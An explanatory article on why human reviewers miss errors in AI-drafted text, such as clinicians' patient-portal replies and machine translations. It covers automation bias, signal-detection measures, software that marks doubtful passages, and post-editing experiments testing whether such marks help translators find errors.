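# Designing AI drafts so that human reviewers read them critically

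## Why do people miss errors in AI drafts?

An AI draft is a text, program, report or analysis that an AI system writes and a person must check before anyone uses it. This reviewer approves, edits or rejects the draft. Translators have corrected machine translations for years. Programmers now do the same with code, radiologists with reports on scans, and family doctors with replies to their patients. These reviewers are responsible for drafts they did not write, and in experiments they often miss a large share of the mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried changing the draft or the steps of the review so that people catch more of them.

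### Twenty doctors, eighteen replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to each respond to 18 patient messages in a simulation of a patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their clinic. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it.

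Four of the 18 drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a trade-press account of the study, lists them. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child showed textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

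*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians from PcMED Project, reports how 20 doctors handled four faulty AI drafts. On average a doctor let through two thirds of them, and only one doctor fixed all four. Each error got past at least 65% of the doctors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies without any edits. Five doctors caught the error involving ketoacidosis. In the survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts safe to use.

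These results are bad, but every doctor had a draft on the screen, so we can't tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing from a blank page. Some of the misses may be due to haste or ignorance. A doctor who has not kept up with vaccination guidance will give outdated advice with or without an AI. Attributing the misses to the draft would require a comparison with the same doctors doing the same work without AI.

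### What the machine's output adds

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine invented patients each, with a list of drugs to prescribe for each patient. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases the prescribing software correctly flagged that drug, and in another third there were no alerts. In the rest, the software did not flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available on the same screens.

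Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. When the software was running but did not flag the drug, they missed it in 78%. A false alert led them to withhold a safe drug in 64% of cases, against 7% when no alert appeared. Every student worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill cannot explain these gaps. The 78% figure may be somewhat inflated because the missed error was paired with a false alert, and a student who had just removed one drug may have felt that the search was over. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a measurable difference, which counts against the idea that people rely on software only when they are busy.

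This is called automation bias, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to errors of commission, which are accepting something wrong in the machine's output, as when a doctor sends the outdated vaccination advice. It also leads to errors of omission, which are missing a problem because the machine did not point to it, as when a doctor overlooks the signs of a clot that the draft never mentioned. A single draft can cause both, like the reply about stomach viruses, which offered a wrong explanation and left out the right one.

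Specialists show the bias as well as students. Radiologists have misread mammograms on the suggestion of a supposed AI program, and in another study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. But the size of the bias varies a good deal. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments. That rate understates the effect of bad advice, because the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right. Even so, the effect was much smaller than among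 the prescribing students.

### Checking is a different job from writing

A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to ask what could be going on with the patient, while a reviewer already has an answer and naturally asks whether anything in it looks wrong. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from a real patient portal. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

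Someone proofreading the draft might have found nothing to correct, because its answer was not absurd. The fault was a missing question, which a reviewer could find only by doing the thinking needed to write the draft from scratch. Checking a draft can therefore take much more work than the person asking for it expects.

A draft saves the most time for the person who changes the least, which gives reviewers an incentive to leave it alone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth research, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages when they start from a draft, but he thinks a doctor who has to change three quarters of the text may spend longer than on writing it from scratch. These are his impressions, and the team has not yet timed the editing. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested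 labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI.

People who won't check a draft fully look for shortcuts. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of AI output as signs of its accuracy. Judging by fluency makes some sense with human authors, because someone who writes carelessly has often thought carelessly too. But an AI system writes smoothly whether or not the content is right, so fluency is a much weaker sign of accuracy in its drafts.

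Citations can mislead reviewers in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with a language model's help. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if the answer had no supporting citation, but 35% of the time if it had one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. Overall, they still did better with the model, answering 83% of questions correctly compared with 71% alone.

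A draft also affects people who intend to change it, because a first number or idea pulls later judgments toward it. This effect is called anchoring. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who wrote advertisements with a language model as ghostwriter stayed so close to its first versions that the finished advertisements were less varied. A reviewer may likewise edit a reply heavily and still keep the draft's diagnosis.

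### When most drafts are fine

In Biro's study, 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why reviewers missed errors in the other four. They wrote that complacency grows as a machine becomes more reliable, and that a run of good drafts may have caused a vigilance decrement, the psychologists' term for the decline of attention over time. A guard watching a quiet monitor, for example, notices less in the second hour than in the first. I would put more weight on the reliability than on the passing of time, because 18 messages make a short session.

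The better-documented effect concerns how rare the errors are. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of simulated bags that held a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Across this literature, rarity alone can push miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. The pooled analysis found that people missed more targets when they were rare because they wanted much more evidence before calling something a target, though they could still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before. Professionals showed the same shift as novices.

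All of this evidence comes from studies of people looking at pictures, letters and luggage, so applying it to prose and code is an inference. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI drafts rarely learn that, so the effect on them may be milder.

Suppose it does carry over, and an AI improves from 10 wrong drafts in 100 to one while the reviewer's miss rate climbs from 10% to 40%. The errors that reach the patient fall from 1 per 100 drafts to 0.4, so the better AI is still safer. But the reviewer now catches 0.6 errors per 100 drafts instead of nine, and the review takes nearly as much work as before.

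### Which errors get through in live use

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied how clinicians handle AI drafts in practice. They used a second AI system to label errors, from a list of 59 types, in AI drafts for 1,570 patient messages from Stanford Health Care. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts, which contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and discarded 1,438, which contained 989 errors (0.69 per draft).

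So clinicians do filter, and the filter works best on what anyone can see. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8 percentage points less frequent among the used drafts, and a lack of empathy 4 points less. Data from the wrong patient and wrong names in the greeting were also rarer. A few subtle clinical errors went the other way and were more common in the drafts that clinicians used:

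- failing to direct the patient to more urgent care (up 1.1 points)
- departing from clinical guidelines or the standard of care (up 0.9)
- leaving out "safety net" instructions, which cover what to do if symptoms get worse (up 0.4)
- not considering other possible diagnoses (up 0.3)

The pattern fits Biro's clot and ketoacidosis cases, but the evidence for it is weak. With 132 used drafts, a difference of 1.1 points is only one or two messages. The AI checker's labels matched a physician's exactly on only 50 of 100 messages, and the physician found more faults in clinical reasoning than the checker did. If the checker misses the same subtle faults as clinicians, the used drafts contain more errors than it counted. The counts also cover the drafts rather than the messages sent, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending.

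An unused draft doesn't prove that anyone read it critically. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of AI drafts, but the unused drafts included those written for the many messages that nobody answered.

### Measuring critical reading

To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers need two measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of work with AI, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious of everything. The published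 summaries of Biro's study give a hit rate of about a third but no false-alarm rate. By hit rate alone, a doctor who rewrote all 18 replies would have scored highest.

The two rates combine into a single measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

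The formula assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for drafts that are wrong. The reviewer flags a draft when this impression passes a threshold. In this model, d′ is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and sound drafts. Someone who flags drafts at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 drafts, 10 of which are wrong, and catches 4 of the 10 but wrongly flags 6 of the 190 good ones. The hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 6/190, or about 3.2%. Their z-scores are about −0.25 and −1.86, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.6. The reviewer judged 4 wrong drafts and 184 good ones correctly, so accuracy is 188/200, or 94%.

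Someone who approves all 200 drafts without reading them is still 95% accurate, because 190 of the drafts are fine. Our reviewer flagged 10 and approved 190, the same numbers as a flawless reviewer would have. An organisation that tracks accuracy or approval rate therefore learns almost nothing about whether reviewers are paying attention.

The same reviewer could catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. With d′ still at 1.6, catching 8 of the 10 errors would mean wrongly flagging about 42 good drafts, and accuracy would drop to 78%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm. Under the formula that Peh and colleagues give for the best threshold, a reviewer who sees 19 good drafts for every bad one, and for whom both mistakes matter equally, should flag a draft only if its appearance is at least 19 times as likely in a bad draft as in a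 good one. If a miss matters 19 times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag any draft whose appearance is at least as likely in a bad draft as in a good one. Seen this way, the prevalence effect is a sensible response to rare errors by people who act as though a miss is no worse than a false alarm, although in medicine it is often far worse.

Lyell's results look worse when measured by d′ than in percentages. If we pool all the students and count each withheld drug as a flag, d′ is about 1.5 without alerts, 3.0 with correct alerts and −1.1 with faulty ones. The negative value means that students given faulty alerts were more likely to withhold a safe drug than a dangerous one.

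The measure needs a fair number of errors. A reviewer who catches four errors out of ten could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. When a reviewer catches none or all, z becomes infinite, and the usual correction adds 0.5 to each count. For the person who approved all 200 drafts unread, that correction gives a d′ of about 1.1, purely because good drafts so outnumber bad ones. The raw counts should always be reported with the score. The measure also requires someone to know which drafts were wrong, and in daily work nobody does.

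At least three remedies aim to help reviewers catch more errors. Uncertainty marks highlight passages that software rates as likely to be wrong, so reviewers know where to look hardest. In judgment-first review, reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI draft, so they have an independent opinion to compare it with. Planted errors are mistakes that someone adds to drafts on purpose, both to measure what share of them reviewers catch and to keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop expecting them.

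## How does software decide which passages to mark as doubtful?

Software scores each word, sentence or claim in a draft for how likely it is to be wrong, then highlights everything above a threshold. The score can come from the model that wrote the draft, from a second model trained on human corrections, or from a comparison with a source document. Much of the research comes from machine translation, where the task is called quality estimation. A quality estimation system predicts where a translation is wrong without seeing a correct version.

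### Precision and recall

A marker can miss errors, and it can mark correct text. Recall is the share of errors that it marks. Precision is the share of its marks that fall on errors.

Suppose a draft has 100 sentences, 5 of them wrong, and the marker flags 4 of the 5 along with 14 of the 95 good sentences. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/18, or 22%. Precision is low mostly because the draft has so few errors. If 20 sentences had been wrong, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have produced 16 correct marks and about 12 wrong ones, for a precision of about 58%. So as the AI that writes the drafts improves, a larger share of the marks will be false alarms unless the marker improves too.

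Lowering the threshold adds marks, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

### Low token probability

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The simplest method marks the words that had a low probability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built a typical version to study how people check medical answers. They took the logarithm of each token's probability, dropped the punctuation, and averaged the logarithms over the pieces of each word. The word's uncertainty was then

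1 − exp(average log-probability)

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has an average log-probability of about −0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.26. The interface shaded words red if their uncertainty was above a threshold, which users could adjust.

Marking low-probability words as doubtful takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But a low probability only means that the model could easily have written something else at that point. If "doctor" and "physician" would both fit, they share the probability, so each looks more doubtful than it is. Names, dates and technical terms are also hard to predict, even when they are correct. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, give the example of "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is an improbable string of words, though it is true of Einstein.

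### Variance with random units switched off

Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a word's probability varies when the model changes slightly. Dropout switches off random units in a neural network during training, and engineers normally disable it afterward. For this method they leave it on, run the same translation through the model several times with different units off each time, and record each word's log-probability. The software marks words whose log-probability varies a lot between passes. If a word has good synonyms, its log-probability may be low on every pass but vary little, so this method should raise fewer false alarms over unusual wording.

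The gain from dropout passes is modest. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On Wikipedia passages in six languages, random marks scored 0.34, low token probability 0.43 and the variance over ten dropout passes 0.47. The extra passes take computing power, and the method needs access to the model itself. It also doesn't work on models without dropout layers, which ruled out one of the three models compared.

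### Agreement among sampled answers

Software can also find doubtful claims by asking a model the same question many times and checking which parts of the answer change. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, an open language model. For each question, they generated one main answer and 20 more samples with some randomness. A second model split the main answer into claims and classified each sample as supporting, contradicting or not mentioning each claim. A claim's uncertainty is the number of samples that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, its uncertainty is 4/16, or 25%.

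Because the comparison is between meanings, synonyms do little harm. The price is 10 to 20 times the computation of a single answer.

Five independent annotators then checked 2,000 of these claims against outside references. Of the 291 claims with an uncertainty of at least 50%, 78% were wrong. The researchers audited 45 of the correct ones and found that 40 were not mistakes in the procedure, because the samples really did conflict and the main answer happened to be right. Among the other 1,709 claims, 8.6% were wrong, which accounts for about 147 of the roughly 373 errors. Marking every claim at or above 50% would therefore have given a precision of 78% and a recall of about 61%.

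### Probes of internal states

Once trained, SpanUQ predicts from a single answer what the sampling would have shown, and adds less than 3% to the running time. It is a probe, a small network that takes the language model's hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes text. For Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ averages the states from layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40, where the researchers found the strongest signal. It then proposes up to 32 passages, each with a start, an end and an uncertainty score. The probe was trained to match that score to the rate of contradiction among the 20 samples.

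Given a claim that most samples contradicted and one that most supported, SpanUQ scored the contradicted claim as more uncertain 94% of the time. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did so 60% of the time. But a probe can do well on this test by copying the sampling method, including its mistakes, so the comparison with human judgments is more informative. Annotators found 18.6% of passages wrong. After the researchers removed the fifth that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. At those rates, marking 200 of 1,000 passages would catch 102 of the 186 errors, for a recall of 55%, and 51% of the marked passages would be wrong, which is the precision. Marking the same number by token entropy would catch about 35% of the errors.

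Each language model needs its own probe, and training the probe requires the model's hidden states. A clinic that rents a model over the internet usually can't get them.

### Why confident errors escape

All four methods measure how easily the model could have written something different, without checking the text against outside evidence. If the training data repeat a false claim or predate a change in the facts, the model may give the false version a high probability, keep it when some of its units are switched off, and repeat it in every sample. Researchers call this a confident error. The outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination in Biro's study could be one, since older texts on the subject would tend to agree.

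Asking a model whether its own claims are true does little to identify the doubtful ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested models this way, Qwen3-14B rated 93.8% of its claims true, and its ratings separated doubtful claims from sound ones barely better than chance.

### Learning from human annotations and edits

A second model can instead learn to mark errors from thousands of translations in which annotators have highlighted the errors and graded their severity. XCOMET, a widely used model of this kind, estimates the probability that each token is part of a minor, major or critical error. GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) present in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, lists each error with its surrounding words, to show which occurrence is meant when a word appears twice.

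Since these models work from the original text as well as the translation, they can catch errors that the translating model made with high confidence, but they still miss many errors. On English–Italian translations, Sarti and colleagues found that the two sizes of XCOMET had 51–60% precision but only 26–32% recall at their default settings. They warned that translators who assume the marks are complete may overlook the remaining errors. Replacing XCOMET's yes-or-no labels with its underlying probabilities gave better results, because users can then choose the threshold.

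Edits are easier to collect as training data, because every corrected draft supplies them. A model trained on them learns to predict which words a person will change. But people change words for reasons of taste as well as accuracy. To address this, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had three translators edit every text when preparing *QE4PE* (2025), a study of marking doubtful passages for professional translators. They counted a passage as a major error if all three changed it and as a minor one if two did.

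Errors that translators overlook are a worse problem, and agreement between editors doesn't solve it. These errors stay unedited, so they enter the training data as correct text. A model that learned perfectly from such data would fail to mark the same errors that reviewers already miss.

### Checking claims against a source

In the last method, a language model is prompted to quote each faulty passage in the draft and give a reason, using a source document and a list of error types. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried this on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from raw data. The error types included contradictions, such as a forecast of rain for a day that the data show as dry, and "not checkable" claims, which the data can neither confirm nor refute.

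The models' marks agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. More reasoning did not necessarily help. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to reason step by step, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, because it tended to produce reasons not to mark them.

A source check can catch a confident error if the source covers the point and is correct. Like every method here, it is poor at flagging omissions, because software can only highlight words that are in the draft. The draft in the Dartmouth example, which never raised the possibility of pregnancy, might get no marks.

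### How accurate are the best marks now?

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent detailed test. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers used two linguists' marks as the reference and scored the third linguist and the software against them in the same way. The general-purpose language models received short instructions and two worked examples. A combined system used Claude Opus 4.6 to merge the marks of all three models.

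| Marker | Recall | Precision | Recall on major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 47% | 44% | 65% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 47% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 51% | 68% |
| Three models combined | 60% | 46% | 82% |

On this test the best software matches or beats an expert, at about a twenty-eighth of the cost. Judging by the expert's score, though, professionals agree little about what counts as an error, so some marks counted as wrong may be on real faults that the other two did not mark. The results also depend on the reference annotations. On English–Italian translations, where annotators had marked errors much more sparsely, the combined system had 70% recall and about 10% precision, while a second human annotator had 25% recall and 20% precision.

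Results also depend on the scoring rule. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) notes that the field has no established way to score error detection. Popov and colleagues counted a mark as correct if it shared even one character with a reference error. When they gave credit in proportion to the overlap, Claude's precision fell from 47% to 31%. The lenient rule may partly explain why their results look better than those of the field's 2025 competition, which also covered 16 language pairs and earlier models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) still reported significant gaps between software and people in that competition.

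### When marks help

Even an accurate marker can leave a reviewer worse off, because marks may draw attention away from everything else. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors in a draft without marks. With marks, the same reviewer catches 90% of the marked errors but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the marker's recall is r, the reviewer now catches

0.9r + 0.3(1 − r)

of all errors. This exceeds 0.6 only when 0.6r is greater than 0.3, so recall must be above one half.

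At these invented catch rates, the combined system's recall of 60% would raise the share of errors the reviewer catches from 60% to 66%. The reviewer would catch 79% of major errors if the same rates apply to them. With XCOMET-XXL's marks, the reviewer's overall share would fall to 41%.

More generally, if the reviewer catches a share c of errors without marks, a share a of marked errors and a share b of unmarked ones, and a is larger than b, marks help when

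r > (c − b)/(a − b)

The recall required depends heavily on b. If reviewers still caught 50% of unmarked errors, recall above 25% would be enough, but if they caught only 10%, the marker would need recall above 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, and that assumption would lower b. Precision is not in the formula, but it also matters because every false alarm takes time, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong in marked passages may stop looking closely, which lowers a.

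Experiments with translators and programmers must therefore measure how much less attention reviewers give to unmarked text when other passages are marked. A low catch rate on unmarked errors does not prove that the marks caused it, because the errors that software misses may also be harder for people to catch. The fair test is to compare how often reviewers catch those same errors when the rest of the draft has marks and when it has none.

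## Do marked passages help translators and other editors find errors?

The most careful tests of marks come from post-editing, the correction of machine translations by hand. In two experiments, professional translators fixed more planted errors when the draft had marks, but they did not become consistently faster. It is much less clear whether they also fixed more of the translation software's own errors.

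### The QE4PE experiment

Sarti and colleagues recruited 42 professionals for QE4PE, and 24 of them edited the drafts that the experiment compares. Six others had corrected the same texts in advance, and the researchers turned their edits into one of the sets of marks. The remaining 12 annotated the errors left at the end. Half of the 24 editors worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. An open translation model, NLLB 3.3B, had produced the drafts from social media posts and medical abstracts.

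The researchers timed everyone in a practice round and then spread fast and slow editors evenly over four conditions, with three editors per language in each:

- no marks
- marks from model uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout
- marks from XCOMET, the model trained on human annotations of errors
- marks from human consensus, based on the earlier translators' edits

The human marks represented the best marking that future software might achieve. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts for each language. In one medical abstract, they deleted the "no" from a finding of no significant differences. Elsewhere they swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and replaced one enzyme's name with another's.

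None of the marks made editors consistently faster. The researchers compared each editor's pace with their pace in a later round in which nobody had marks. On medical abstracts, two thirds of the editors who had worked with marks were slower with them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suspect that the type of error explains this. A translator who sees a marked medical term may stop to check terminology, while a clumsy phrase in a post takes seconds to fix.

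Editors without marks fixed 44% of the planted errors, and editors with marks fixed 60–63%, which is about 40% more in relative terms. The paper's figure of 16–20% more errors is the difference in percentage points.

Much of that gain comes from one document with three corrupted acronyms. The six editors without marks fixed none of them, while those with marks fixed between 28% and 50%, depending on the condition. Without that document, the gain shrinks to 8–13 points. Marks did not help editors restore the deleted "no", arguably the most dangerous of the 13 errors. Half the editors restored it without marks, and between a third and a half did with marks, although both kinds of software had marked it in both languages.

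The planted errors were a small part of the errors in these drafts. To measure the rest, the annotators went through 148 randomly chosen segments, each one or a few sentences long, and counted the errors in every edited version. The raw translations contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| Marks | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
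| None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Model uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| XCOMET | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Human consensus | 63% | 6 | 32 |

By this count, editors who saw the software's marks left more major errors than editors without marks in three of the four comparisons. Editors who saw human marks left the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch. Each count is an average over only three editors, so one careless translator could account for a large part of a difference, and the results are too weak to conclude that the marks did harm. But the gain on planted errors came from the same editors, so it is somewhat doubtful too.

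### Do marks find errors or provoke edits?

Italian translators with marks changed more than twice as much text as those without, whichever type of marks they had. Dutch translators with marks changed about a third less text than those without.

Marks can lead to more editing without making it better, because a translator who sees a coloured word may feel obliged to change it. The marks will then seem to predict edits very well even if they are in the wrong places. To test for this, Sarti and colleagues compared the marks from each condition with the edits of people who had seen no marks. These editors should have changed the marked passages more often than the rest of the text if the marks were on real problems, and no more often if the marks only provoked edits.

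For XCOMET's marks, the share of text that editors changed was as follows. (The figures for unmarked text follow from ratios in the paper.)

| Editors | Italian, marked text | Italian, unmarked text | Dutch, marked text | Dutch, unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the marks | 28% | 14% | 24% | 7% |
| Did not see them | 14% | 4% | 28% | 12% |

The bottom row shows that editors who could not see the marks changed the marked text 3.5 times as often as the unmarked text in Italian, and 2.3 times as often in Dutch. For marks placed at random, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.2. So the marks fall on passages that professionals want to change anyway, although some of those changes will be matters of taste.

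Judging from the rows, seeing the marks may have affected editing differently in the two languages. In Italian, editors who saw the marks edited the marked text twice as much and the rest more than three times as much, perhaps because the marks made them suspicious of the whole draft. In Dutch, editors who saw the marks made fewer changes overall, but they changed the marked text about as often as those who didn't, and nearly all the decline was in unmarked text. The other two kinds of marks show the same pattern in both languages.

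Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast, which they report was consistent across the translators in each language. It may also be that the three Italians who worked without marks happened to be light editors, which would make any other group seem to edit heavily by comparison. They changed only 5% of the text, compared with 14% for the three Dutch translators in the same condition.

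### When every planted error has a mark

Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, reduced this problem by having every translator work in every condition. Eight professionals each corrected eight Dutch translations of 200-word English texts, half news and half medical. Two of the translations had no marks, and two had marks from XCOMET. Another two had marks wherever a language model called xTower would have changed the wording. The last two also had xTower's marks, and its proposed wording appeared when the translator moved the mouse over a mark.

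The researchers planted two critical errors in each text, such as a serious mistranslation, an omission or a change to a negation. Each translator had two texts per condition, so the whole group had 32 chances to find an error in each condition, four per translator.

| Condition | Planted errors fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| XCOMET's marks | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| xTower's marks | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
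| xTower's marks and suggestions | 27 of 32 | 84.4% |

The paper reports the same percentages but different counts, such as 125 of 128 errors fixed. That would be 98%, so the counts above are based on the percentages and the study design. Two different translators saw each planted error in each condition, which makes the comparison fairer than QE4PE's. However, the difference is only nine more errors fixed, among eight people.

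A bigger limitation is that XCOMET missed five of the 16 planted critical errors and xTower missed six. The researchers wanted to know whether marks help people spot critical errors, so they marked the missed ones by hand. Their result therefore shows what marks could do if software found every critical error.

A rough calculation suggests that the unaided software would still have helped with these errors. It assumes that XCOMET marks 11 of 16 errors and that translators fix 90.6% of marked errors, as they did here. If they still fix unmarked errors at the usual rate of 62.5%, they fix 82% overall. If they stop noticing unmarked errors, they fix 62%, almost the same as without marks.

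Software finds those blunt errors more easily than ordinary ones, though. In the earlier English–Italian test, XCOMET marked only 26–32% of ordinary errors. If 30% of errors were marked and translators again caught 90.6% of those, they would still have to fix half of the unmarked errors just to do as well as they did without marks.

The procedure may also have helped, because translators had to remove every coloured mark before handing in the text, either by editing the words or by pressing a button to clear the marks from the sentence. People might pay less attention to the marks in an interface that lets them leave the marks in place.

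Neither speed nor overall quality improved in any condition. One experienced translator scored the final texts, and the averages were nearly the same with and without marks. This is consistent with the planted-error result, because marks led to about half an extra correction per 200-word text, which would barely change a general quality score even if the correction restored a missing "not". The experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement, since it had eight translators who differed a lot from one another.

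### Errors outside the marks

Neither research team designed its experiment to measure whether marks make people read the rest of the draft less carefully, but QE4PE's results for individual planted errors allow a small comparison.

XCOMET marked six of the 13 planted errors in both languages, four in only one language, and three in neither. Editors who saw XCOMET's marks fixed 78% of the six errors marked in both languages, compared with 61% for editors who saw no marks. For the three errors marked in neither language, editors who saw marks elsewhere in the text fixed 36%, compared with 39% for editors who saw no marks.

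Results differed widely across the three unmarked errors, so that finding is less reassuring than it sounds. All six editors without marks dealt with a passage that did not belong in the translation, but only half of those with XCOMET's marks did, which is the kind of loss that marks might cause. None of the editors without marks fixed a wrong acronym, while about a quarter of those with marks did. The same segment contained a second wrong acronym, which XCOMET had marked in Italian, so some editors may have looked at the first because it was near the marked one. On the third error, also an acronym, editors with marks did slightly better.

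The Dutch editing figures are more worrying, because editors who saw XCOMET's marks changed 7% of the unmarked text, compared with 12% for editors who saw no marks. Some of the changes that the first group skipped may have been matters of taste, and skipping those did no harm.

Whether marks help overall depends on the share of errors they cover. If the catch rate rises 17 points for marked errors and falls three points for unmarked ones, as in the small comparison, marks help as long as they cover more than about 15% of the errors. If catches in unmarked text instead fell in proportion to the Dutch edits, a catch rate of 61% would drop to about 36%, and the marks would have to cover about 60% of errors to make up for it. XCOMET's 26–32% lies between these two thresholds, so we can't tell from the existing data whether its marks help with ordinary errors. A fair test would need far more than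 three unmarked errors.

### Why translators said the marks didn't help

Most translators in QE4PE said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One complained that the marks were "more of an eye distraction". In *Smarter edits?*, five of the eight translators said marks made no difference to the errors they spotted, although as a group they fixed 62.5% of the planted errors without marks and 90.6% with them.

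Part of the explanation is that the benefit was too small for any one person to see. In QE4PE, marks helped editors find about two more planted errors each, in a task spread over two weeks. In *Smarter edits?*, they helped translators find about one more error each across two texts. Translators who fix a marked error also can't know whether they would have found it unaided, and nobody told these translators which errors they had missed.

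The drawbacks are easy to notice by comparison. Translators in *Smarter edits?* changed only about half of the passages that software had marked, so the other marks interrupted them without leading to an edit. Three of the eight translators said that marks slowed them down, mainly because they had to examine and delete wrong ones. Some translators in QE4PE noticed that the marks had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, which was probably wise and may have kept them from overlooking unmarked errors.

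The translators may also have been right about most of their work, since overall quality did not clearly improve in either experiment. However, they seem to have been wrong about a few serious errors, which are hard to notice from one's own experience but matter a great deal to readers.

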